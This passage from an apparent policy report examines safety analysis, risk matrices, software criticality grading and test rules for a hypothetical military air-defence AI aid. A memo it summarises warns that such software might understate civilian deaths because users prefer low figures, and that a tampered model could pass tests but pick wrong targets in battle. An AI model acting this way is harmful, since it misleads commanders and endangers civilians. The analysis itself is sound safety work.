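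### Analysing the team early in design

A force can restore a crew's checks easily while the system is still a drawing, but not after it has closed posts and bought equipment. In December 2025, three authors from the company Synoptix proposed a way to look for such problems at the design stage. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, set out five steps:

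1. Draw the activities of the people and the machine side by side, each as a cycle of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting.
2. Mark every point where information passes between them.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Adapt those failures to the particular system.
5. Trace their causes backwards and their effects forwards through the drawing.

The general list comes from "lenses", sets of questions the analyst uses to examine the same exchange in different ways. One lens covers whether people use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. Another covers how often the machine's output is acceptable, whether its errors form a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same answer, whether a tiny change in the input changes the answer, how the system reports its confidence, and whether performance declines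 gradually at the edge of the operating envelope.

The worked example is an imaginary aid that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. Larwood and colleagues trace one failure, in which the controller cannot understand a recommendation. The controller may learn to ignore the aid, or may follow its advice blindly. They find that the failure could come from unusual data at the edge of the envelope, or from a sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. They suggest training, monitoring controllers for unusual patterns of acceptance, and warnings near the edge of the envelope, though they admit that the edge may be hard to detect.

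The designers of the air-defence aid would have found the flickering labels early if they had asked the question about tiny changes. Larwood and colleagues recommend damping that kind of instability, as the thirty-second delay does, but the delay contributed to the loss of the airliner in the swapped-track scenario. Only the final step, tracing, would reveal that danger, and Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed method for that step.

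Their paper illustrates the approach but does not validate it. It includes no trial on a real project, no comparison with STPA and no check of whether two teams would find the same failures. Larwood and colleagues say the approach is not exhaustive and should not replace established safety analysis.

### Limits of these methods

All these methods depend on the analyst's model of the system. If a contractor can change the aid's settings overnight but the diagram leaves out the contractor, no scenario will include those changes. Leveson and Thomas also note that a control structure usually omits physical layout, so it would not show how a fire could spread from a generator to the launcher.

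Even trained analysts may disagree about basics such as what counts as a hazard. McCarthy, whose thesis Leveson supervised, lists a friendly aircraft within range of the missiles as a hazard, while conceding that nobody could remove it without abandoning the mission. It would not count under the handbook's later rules, which require a hazard to be a condition that designers want to prevent.

Learned software is also harder to analyze because it may contain no readable rule that an analyst could check for flaws. The analysis can establish that a wrong label would be dangerous, but testing is needed to show when the aid produces one. *From Silos to Systems* found that the search for unsafe commands needed little modification for AI, and that some of those commands came from poor coordination between teams rather than technical failure. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to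 Loss of Control Risk* (2026), analysts have only recently started to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems.

The work also takes skilled people. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) tells newcomers they need training and practice with a qualified instructor. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, partly because new analysts may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. Pereira and colleagues point out that an STPA does end, once the team has examined every command. But the battery has about ten commands, each with four unsafe forms. Three situations for each form and three scenarios for each situation would make about 360 scenarios, a lot for a project on Britain's three-month fast track.

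STPA gives no probabilities for any of these scenarios. It can show that swapped tracks could kill airline passengers, but not whether this would happen once a month or once a century. Leveson and Thomas reply that software does not fail at random and that people are bad at judging rare events. They have seen projects wrongly dismiss plausible hazards as extremely unlikely. But an official with 360 scenarios and money for five safeguards still has to choose which scenarios to address. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, suggest an STPA-informed risk matrix that replaces probability with a measure of how effective the safeguards are.

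## Scoring risks by likelihood and severity

STPA can leave an official with hundreds of unranked scenarios. The usual way to rank them is with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood and severity. The method is quick and familiar, but its results depend heavily on where its designers set the boundaries between categories.

### The MIL-STD-882E matrix

Under MIL-STD-882E, a team first places each possible mishap in one of four severity categories. A mishap needs to meet only one of a category's criteria, which include environmental damage.

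| Severity | Harm to people | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Less than $100,000 |

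The team then estimates the probability of the mishap and reads off the risk level.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
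| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The Department of Defense (DoD) prefers measured rates, but a team that has none can choose a level from a verbal description. For example, "occasional" means "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". A sixth level, "eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist, so a team cannot assign it on the basis of training or warnings, however extensive.

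The numbers in brackets are examples DoD offers as guidance. In 2005 a speaker at the NDIA, an American defence industry association, said that a committee had set the figures in an earlier version of the standard. The committee had too few levels to make each one ten times rarer than the last, so it jumped from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

That jump matters for the air-defence aid because the battery using it can become ten times more dangerous to airliners and keep the same rating. In the earlier examples, the battery shot down between one airliner in 100,000 and one in 10,000, depending on how well the operators checked the labels. Every rate in that range is "remote" and the harm is "catastrophic", so the risk is always "serious".

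The team can also change the rating without changing the battery. DoD lets the team count mishaps per missile fired, per flight hour, per year of service or in some other way, as long as it documents its definitions. Suppose 20,000 airliners pass the battery each year. Even if the chance of shooting down each one is only one in 100,000, the battery would shoot down an average of 0.2 airliners a year, which makes the mishap "frequent" and the risk "high". An official would learn more from "one airliner every five years, on average" than from either rating.

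The severity scale also has a top category, "catastrophic", which applies equally to the death of one soldier, the deaths of 200 passengers and the loss of an empty $10 million drone.

The standard is old but still in force. Green noted in 2023 that it contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reported that a September 2023 amendment added a definition of civilian harm and told programmes to identify the requirements for reducing it. Hales lists no change to the matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a review had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new version would follow if the department approved one. The matrix was still in use in May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules, referred to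 its risk levels.

### How DAGR adds up risks

DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, or DAGR, gives each risk a numerical score, and a team can add the scores up. The team first decides what counts as an extreme, major, modest or minor consequence for its project. It then places the probability of each event in one of four bands: very unlikely (about 0 to 20%), unlikely (21 to 50%), likely (51 to 80%) or very likely (81 to 100%). A table gives the score for each combination of consequence and probability. DoD's examples are consistent with ranking each from 1 to 4 and multiplying the two ranks, so a likely event (3) with an extreme consequence (4) scores 12.

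Next, the team decides how to deal with each risk and scores it again. In DoD's example, the team's strategy reduces the likelihood of an extreme social risk from likely to very unlikely, which lowers the risk's score from 12 to 4. DoD recommends dealing with risks in the data first, then in infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and finally the running of the model, because a weakness at an early stage undermines the later ones.

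The team then adds up the risk scores within each of the six factors. For example, if three technological risks score 1, 3 and 3, the technological total is 7.

A final step covers AI systems that depend on other AI systems. The team estimates the strength of the dependency as a percentage, multiplies the other system's total for each factor by that percentage, and adds the result to its own system's total for that factor. If the other system has a social total of 7 after mitigation and the dependency is 30%, the team adds 2.1 to its own system's social total. If each system depends on the other, the team repeats the calculation in the opposite direction, perhaps with a different percentage. DoD's example uses 30% one way and 70% the other.

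The decision maker sets the limits. In DoD's example, a system is acceptable if every risk scores below 6, there is zero risk of human and environmental harm, and each factor totals less than 30. A team whose system exceeds its limits should refer the decision to a higher authority.

### Testing the arithmetic

DAGR and MIL-STD-882E come from the same department but rate the same risk very differently. In DAGR, an extreme harm with a 15% chance of happening is "very unlikely" and scores 4, which is below the example limit of 6, so it passes. In the MIL-STD-882E matrix, a catastrophic mishap with the same probability is "frequent" and gets the worst rating.

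An extreme harm's DAGR score also stops falling once its probability is below 20%, in the lowest band. Cutting the chance from 15% to one in a million leaves the score at 4, so a team that cares only about the score has no reason to make the improvement. All the error rates in the air-defence example fall in this band. DoD doesn't say what period the probabilities cover either, although a 15% chance per year is much worse than a 15% chance over a system's whole life.

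The condition of zero human harm would catch some of these risks. If the 15% harm was to people, the system would fail the example test whatever its score. But no weapon could meet that condition, and neither could software that advises a missile crew. A weapons team would have to drop it and rely on the limit of 6, which lets those same harms through. A better condition would set a maximum rate for each kind of death or injury, which the team could compare with test results.

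Adding the scores creates another problem. Thirty trivial risks that score 1 each total 30 and fail the example limit, while a single extreme harm with a 15% chance adds only 4. A factor could contain seven extreme harms, each with a 15% chance, and still pass with a total of 28. If the seven were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 68%.

The total also depends on how finely the team divides its list, so a more careful analysis can give the same system a worse result. "The battery destroys an airliner" scores 4 as one entry. If the team splits it into eight causes and scores each as an extreme harm, the total is 32 and the system fails.

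These problems arise because the scores are ranks, so a score of 12 is worse than a score of 4, but not necessarily three times worse. A drop from "likely" to "very unlikely" could be from 51% to 20% or from 80% to one in a million, and DAGR's score falls by eight points either way.

The percentage for dependencies makes the result look more exact than it is. Suppose the aid receives its tracks from another AI program that has a technological total of 7, and the dependency is 30%. The team adds 2.1 to the aid's technological total. But if that program swaps the tracks of a jet and an airliner, the aid may mislabel the airliner, and the 30% figure would not make a resulting crash any less severe. The 2.1 goes into a factor total, so the score for "the battery destroys an airliner" stays at 4 unless someone changes it. The 2.1 also stays under technology, even though the harm would be operational.

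DoD can fairly reply that the guide is meant to prompt discussion, not to serve as a set of "go/no-go criteria", and that it tells teams to consider whether to count a dependency at all. The arithmetic does little harm when used that way, but a busy official who sees "28, limit 30" on a slide may mistake the score for a measurement.

### Is DAGR still in use?

DAGR is part of a toolkit for checking AI projects. DoD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes DAGR as the basis of the toolkit's SHIELD assessment, which identifies a project's risks. It also announces a plan to expand DAGR into a full risk management framework in the 2024 financial year. Johnson (2025), the Pentagon's Chief of Responsible AI, still presented SHIELD as part of the toolkit in September 2025.

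The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) used to offer the tools as the *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit*. By August 2026 it had renamed them the *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*. The new description is almost identical to the old one, but it lists only "potential risks" as what the toolkit helps with, instead of "potential risks and ethical considerations". Neither description mentions DAGR.

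In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. It said that the office's mission had not changed and that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts nevertheless urged the office to publish as much about its work as it used to.

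So DAGR is probably still available in a toolkit that teams may choose to use, but it is unclear how many do. Teams that use it may not get much help. The office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). At that time the department reported 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

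### The case against risk matrices, and the case for them

Many of DAGR's faults are common to risk matrices in general. The best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), examines their mathematical properties and names 882C, an earlier version of the American standard, among the documents that had made them popular.

Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often end up in the same box, as the best and worst error rates for the air-defence aid did.

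A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one fault has a 9 in 10,000 chance of killing 200 passengers, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one soldier. The average number of deaths is 0.18 for the first fault and 0.001 for the second, so the first is 180 times worse by that measure. In the MIL-STD-882E matrix, however, the first is "remote" and therefore "serious", while the second is "occasional" and therefore "high". An official who addressed the highest-rated risks first would start with the second fault.

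Cox shows that a matrix can do worse than a random choice when the more severe harms are also the less likely ones. This can happen with a matrix that splits likelihood and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.5. Such a matrix rates a risk "low" if it is below 0.5 on both scales and "medium" if it is above 0.5 on one of them.

| Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
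| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The largest of the three risks gets the lowest rating. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, points out that such patterns are common because many situations mix frequent small harms with rare large ones. Military AI often has this mix. A classifier may mislabel birds every day and an airliner once in several years.

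Frameworks also define the same labels differently. "Very unlikely" means up to about 20% in DAGR but less than 5% in *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's guidance on safety risks. A "critical" harm means multiple deaths in the British matrix but can mean a single permanent partial disability in the American one. Allies who exchange ratings without the definitions could badly misunderstand each other.

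Defenders of matrices value them mainly as an aid to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them very effective for getting quick results in a well-run workshop. For example, if a radar operator rates an error "probable" and an engineer rates it "remote", they have found a disagreement worth discussing. The MOD uses matrices to compare risks across large organisations and to show how senior an official must be to tolerate each one. It tells teams to adapt the likelihood scale to the activity, for instance by counting events per sortie or per round fired. It also warns that a simple risk assessment may not be enough for a complex system such as a weapon, which may need a safety case that sets out evidence about how its risks combine.

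Both sides have a point. A matrix is good enough for deciding that a senior official should look at a risk, but it is a poor way to choose five safeguards for 360 scenarios, because a risk level shows neither what a safeguard costs nor how much harm it would prevent. To choose safeguards, the team should compare estimated rates and numbers of deaths and state the uncertainty, even if the estimates are rough. Cox wrote in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reports growing support for the critique among scientists, engineers and managers, although matrices remain so common that people use them without question.

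### When the main safeguard is a person's check

Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people also use matrices to show that a safeguard works. They score a risk, add the safeguard and score it again. But the second score doesn't show that the safeguard works if the team assumed it would when scoring.

The UK Ministry of Defence builds that assumption into its ratings of residual risk, which run from minor to critical and determine how senior the approving official must be. Rating residual risk makes sense because, if the ministry ignored every safeguard, almost any weapon would be rated critical and the ratings would not distinguish a careful design from a reckless one.

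The assumption is reasonable for a mechanical lock, because engineers can measure how often it sticks. It is much less reasonable for a person, whose alertness and access to other evidence can change within a week. If the battery's operators stop making their own checks, the danger to airliners rises tenfold, but the rating on file is still based on the checks working.

The rule also gives teams a reason to be optimistic about their safeguards. A sentence such as "an operator will verify each hostile label" is easy to write, and it lowers the residual risk on paper. The project may then go to a less senior official, who may be less able to challenge the sentence. JSP 936 offers some protection because it requires senior leaders to keep evidence for their decisions about risk. But it would be safer to require evidence for the safeguard itself before the team may count it toward a lower rating.

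MIL-STD-882E requires teams to verify that each safeguard is in place and validate that it is effective, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. For the battery, a trainer could slip false "hostile" labels into exercises and count how many the operators catch. If they caught 90 out of 100, their true success rate under those conditions would probably be between about 83% and 94%. That range may not hold in a real attack at four in the morning, but it is a better basis for scoring the risk than an untested assumption.

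The team could also report the risk with and without the human check working. For the aid, the rates would be one in 100,000 with the check and one in 10,000 without it, which would show the official how much the risk depends on two operators. The team should give these numbers as well as the ratings, because both rates are "remote" in the American matrix.

### Replacing probability with the strength of the safeguard

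The STPA-informed risk matrix keeps the severity scale of MIL-STD-882E but replaces probability with the effectiveness of the safeguards, so the team doesn't have to guess how likely a risk is. Gregorian and Yoo, two American officers, developed it in a master's thesis at MIT. They distinguish between reducing a risk through the system's design, detecting a problem and responding to it, and relying on training and procedures. In one version the team rates each scenario from the STPA, and in the other it rates the hazards, which are fewer. Gregorian and Yoo apply both versions to a future military helicopter.

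For the air-defence aid, cancelling labels when two tracks come close together would count as a design measure. A low-confidence alarm would count as detection if the crew had time to respond. The operators' check is only a procedure, so if it were the only safeguard, a scenario that could kill airline passengers would keep a poor rating however conscientious the operators were. This corrects the main weakness of the British rule.

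Another advantage of the method for AI is that a team can use it while the system is still being designed, before anyone has measured an error rate. It also shows designers how to improve a rating, which a label such as "remote" or "occasional" does not.

However, the matrix no longer shows how often people would need the safeguard. Suppose one fault occurs every day and another once a century, and the battery has an equally good alarm for both. If the faults are equally severe, they get the same rating, although the crew will have thousands of chances to miss the first alarm and perhaps none to miss the second. Accident records and test results could show how often each fault occurs, but they have no obvious place in the matrix.

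A safeguard's type is also an imperfect guide to how well it works. A well-rehearsed radio call might save more airliners than a badly designed automatic block, particularly if the block depends on a learned model that makes mistakes. The result is still a matrix with a few broad categories, so Cox's objection that very different risks can fall in the same box applies here too.

A sensible team would use the two approaches together. It could rate safeguards by type early in the design, then replace those ratings with measured rates as test results come in. The US Army's aviation safety office has taken some steps in this direction. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, links the steps of STPA to the eight steps of MIL-STD-882E, so that the scenarios produce requirements and test cases. Mutuel calls such analysis "an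 avenue but not a complete solution" and says the office still has to adapt parts of the process for AI, including the criteria for severity and for software's control authority.

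## Grading software by how much control it has

Teams rarely have a failure rate for a software fault to put on the risk matrix's likelihood scale, so MIL-STD-882E has a separate procedure for software. It combines the severity of the possible harm with the degree to which the software can cause that harm before anyone intervenes. The result is the amount of analysis and testing developers must do, not a risk level.

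### Why software gets no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by running a thousand identical pumps until they break. Software doesn't wear out. Every copy of a program has the same flaws, and a flaw causes no failure until the conditions that trigger it arise. The failure rate therefore depends on how often those conditions arise, and an older program's record is little help in predicting how a new one will perform. The Department of Defense says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data.

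Software that learns from data fits this reasoning only in part. A team can run the air-defence aid on 100,000 recorded tracks and count the wrong labels, which gives a measured error rate that few ordinary programs have. But that rate holds only for tracks like the recorded ones, and the enemy can choose to fly in ways that produce different tracks.

### From a hazard to a list of tasks

The team starts with a hazard it has already found, such as the battery firing at a civilian aircraft. It then looks for every software function that could contribute to the hazard and puts each one in a software control category. The team grades functions rather than whole programs because one program may do several jobs. The table paraphrases the five categories and adds an invented example of each.

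| Category | What the software does | Example at a missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nobody can detect a fault and step in before the accident | Fires at incoming missiles with no time for a veto |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information that an operator must act on immediately in a set way | Turns the launcher, while a separate device stops it pointing at the control post |
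| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or supplies critical information for critical decisions, with several independent protections against each hazard | Proposes a launch that a person must confirm from other sources |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but no operator has to act to avoid an accident | Reminds the crew that a filter needs cleaning |
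| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | Schedules the crew's leave |

The team then combines the category with the severity of the harm, rated on the same four levels as in the risk matrix, to get the criticality index.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
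| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum work needed to assess the software.

| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety tests | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety tests | Serious |
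| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety tests | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety tests | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

An index of 1 means that the software needs the closest examination, not that the design is bad. A team may leave some of the work undone, but it must then record the risk level in the last column. The programme manager has to choose between paying for the missing work and preparing a formal case for accepting the risk. The index improves on the risk matrix in one respect, because a team can't get a better grade by guessing that a fault is unlikely.

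If the work uncovers a defect, optional guidance in the standard rates its risk by how many independent protections remain. For a defect that could lead to a catastrophic accident, the risk is high with no protections, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. A human action can count as a protection. Suppose tests show that the aid mislabels airliners whose identification equipment has failed. The risk is serious if the operators still call every pilot by radio, since that leaves one protection, and high if they have stopped calling. The team should not count the commander as a second protection if the commander knows only what the operators report.

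### The same aid in two categories

The Department of Defense defines a control category by how a software function behaves within its system, so a function's category can change when the system around it changes.

Suppose the operators have two minutes for each track and make all their own checks. The aid then fits category 3, because it supplies critical information for a critical decision and the crew has several ways to catch an error. Destroying an airliner is catastrophic, so the index is 2. The developers must therefore analyse the requirements, architecture and design and run in-depth safety tests.

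Category 4 ("influential") covers "safety-related" information, a term the department uses for things whose worst consequence is marginal or negligible. It therefore doesn't suit advice that could lead to worse harm, though a team might prefer it because "influential" sounds like a fair description of advice. The standard is not quite consistent, because its matrix still has an index for category 4 software and catastrophic harm. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper from two US Navy warfare centres, also treats category 3 as the safest possible category for software that supplies safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard.

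Now suppose the battery faces fast missiles, and the operators have eight seconds to confirm each label and no other source of information. The aid displays information that calls for an immediate, set response, and nothing stops the mistake if the label is wrong. That fits category 2, so the index rises to 1 even though the code is the same, and the developers must analyse the code as well. If they don't, the risk is recorded as high.

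Category 1 covers software that itself controls hardware, which the aid does not do. Someone could still argue for category 1 because nobody can catch the error in time, but the index would be 1 either way.

Both grades are inferences from the definitions, because the department gives no example of this kind. But its other rules support them. It wants teams to re-evaluate every category when older software joins a larger system, and it tells programme offices to watch for changes in users and missions as well as in software. A commander who cuts three posts may not think of this as changing the software's safety grade, and the engineers may never hear about the cuts.

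The first grade may also be too generous, because the radio call is the operators' only evidence from outside the aid's data. A strict assessor could decide that one such check does not count as several independent protections, and put the aid in category 2 from the start. The assessor could do the same if the manual required the checks but operators performed them only as a formality.

### Code that reveals little

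Learned software may be unable to move from index 2 to index 1. Nagy and Sivapragasam explain that code analysis at index 1 includes a demanding test called modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tester has to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if an ordinary program labels a track hostile when the track is off its flight route and gives no identification reply, the tester varies the route and the reply separately and checks the label each time.

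A neural network has no such rule to test. Its code is mostly general arithmetic, and its behaviour comes from numbers set during training, often millions of them.

Testing every input would avoid the need to read the code, but the possible inputs far outnumber the 9.8 million combinations of conditions in the earlier example. A picture of ten by ten squares, each black or white, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible versions, and a radar picture contains far more than a hundred squares. Nagy and Sivapragasam accept that exhaustive testing is possible in theory for some designs, but say the calculation time makes it almost infeasible even for small systems.

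They conclude that a team probably could not complete the required work for a learned function at index 1. Unless the department approved different tasks, the team would have to record a high risk, even if the software had performed well in trials. They favour reducing the severity of the possible harm or the software's control over it. For the battery, restoring the operators' independent checks and the time to make them could improve the grade more than a better model would.

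Index 2 also has problems, because it still requires an analysis of the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam leave open what such an analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. Their paper uses a fictional example of two delivery robots carrying hazardous packages, so it shows where the procedure fails but gives no evidence that their remedies work on a fielded weapon. Researchers at SERC, a Pentagon-sponsored systems engineering centre, want testers to go beyond fixed performance scores and search for the conditions in which learned software fails (*2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report*, 2026).

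### The slow revision of MIL-STD-882E

The Pentagon has known about this problem since at least January 2021, when the Air Force drafted a successor standard, MIL-STD-882F. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the draft's cover letter, which says that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, meaning software that always gives the same output for the same input. The letter calls the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking".

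The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some safety tasks for contractors. It was also meant to include a criticality matrix and a criticality index that would grade AI separately from other software, but neither was finished.

Navy-sponsored work suggests some possible tasks. Green describes guidelines by Nagy that set out fourteen, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. The more confidence a team needs in an AI function, the more of these tasks it would presumably carry out. By August 2023 officials were considering whether to expand the standard to include rigour tasks for AI and a plan for managing safety data.

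Much of the delay came from deciding whether the department should keep its own standard at all. Federal agencies must use outside standards where that is lawful and practical. Hales reports that a working group looked at 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that one in December 2022, partly because the standard had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard. The department's standards council then asked for a wider search. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega still listed three open options: adopting an outside standard, cancelling MIL-STD-882E, or revising it. If the council chose revision, the Air Force would publish 882F in increments and then plan an 882G.

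Some offices have not waited for a successor to 882E. By 2024 the Army's aviation safety office had begun to update its own regulation for AI, according to Mutuel. Local rules can take effect sooner, but two services could then grade the same software differently.

### Directive 3000.09 and the advice it leaves out

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, classifies them mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. The January 2023 version covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and perform well under realistic conditions.

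The air-defence aid moved to a stricter grade under MIL-STD-882E when it lost the operators' checks. That loss doesn't change its status under the directive, because a person selects the target with or without the checks. The force might bring the aid under the directive by treating it as part of the battery, which could count as a semi-autonomous weapon. That would be harder if the same software ran in a distant headquarters and only sent out lists of recommended targets.

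In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves a dangerous gap. They write that decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because people presume that a human who makes the final decision is still exercising judgement. In their view, the software has already narrowed the options by then, and it produces recommendations too fast for anyone to verify independently. It might understate the expected civilian deaths because its users prefer a low figure, or favour minor targets that are easy to confirm. An enemy could also tamper with a model so that it behaved normally in tests but picked the wrong targets in battle.

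The memo's evidence for these technical failures comes from experiments with advanced models, so the failures are plausible in military use but not yet shown there. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such systems. A named person would be accountable for each engagement that involved AI targeting, and operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage. The department would also keep readable records of the system's reasoning and conduct a legal review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

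Many other rules already apply. The law of war binds a commander whatever the software recommends. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) lists several more, including joint weapon safety reviews, the policy on civilian harm and the established targeting process. A separate engineering instruction requires lead engineers to apply MIL-STD-882E, whose control categories explicitly include software that only displays information.

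This reply shows that advisory software is regulated, but it is less convincing on human judgement. MIL-STD-882E can make developers examine the aid more closely, but it does not set how long a commander should have to consider a target. A targeting process helps only if the staff have time to follow it. A narrower gap therefore remains, because fast advisory software can shape a decision as much as a semi-autonomous weapon does without falling under the same policy.

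The directive's scope may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. Senator Ruben Gallego's office says one of the aims was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would protect troops and allies if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions without replacing them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

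Congress could settle the question of scope itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put requirements for human judgement into its draft defence bill for 2027, in sections on both autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Legislative text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) also addresses both autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities", and calls for continuous human oversight. A law with such wording could cover the air-defence aid whether or not the aid counted as part of a weapon.

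## Testing whether a system can be trusted with the work

Before a force cuts three jobs at the battery, it should know how often the air-defence aid mislabels an aircraft and how often the crew catches the mistake. Once those jobs are gone, there may be nobody left who can do the work by hand while engineers fix the software.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable, their models are opaque, and developers change them so often that a test result may describe a version no longer in use. Testers therefore have to test a sample of cases and explain why the results are relevant to a real war.

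### What American testers examine, and when

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. The department wants government testers to join at the start, because developers retrain a model many times and because early trials with people may show that the planned way of using it won't work. If operators turned out to need forty seconds to check a label, officers could still change the plan. The department also recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that software always obeys a rule. Engineers could probably prove that the aid never advises "engage" before it has checked the identification signal, but they could not prove that its learned classifier recognises airliners.

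In operational testing, which comes later, an agency independent of the developers tests the whole system in conditions close to those of war. Under federal law, the purpose is to judge the system's suitability for "typical military users", which for the battery means ordinary operators rather than the supplier's engineers. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to do this for AI, starting with four sets of data.

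| Data | Purpose | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check its learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Measure performance in realistic operations | No |

The independent set shares no examples with the others and includes unfamiliar conditions. Testers examine the model alone, then with the rest of the equipment, then with its users.

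They also need more than one measure of success. Suppose the radar follows 10,000 tracks, of which ten are hostile. Software that labelled every track civilian would be 99.9% accurate but miss every hostile aircraft. The manual therefore adds precision, the share of "hostile" labels that are right, and recall, the share of hostile aircraft that the software finds. If the software labels twelve tracks hostile and nine of them are, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%.

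Testers assess users' workload and response times, and whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside its operating envelope. They also check whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. These results are likely to overstate how well users perform in normal service, because a crew may check more carefully under observation than on a dull night shift.

Testing continues once the system is in service. The programme manager must decide in advance what will trigger new tests. Test organisations must help detect changes in the incoming data and support ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version if it performs badly.

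The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a sequence of choices by trial and error. The guidebook also leaves generative AI to later releases. The department's general test rules still apply, but its most detailed rules for AI do not cover the language models that more than a million of its staff have used.

### The operating envelope and the record to beat

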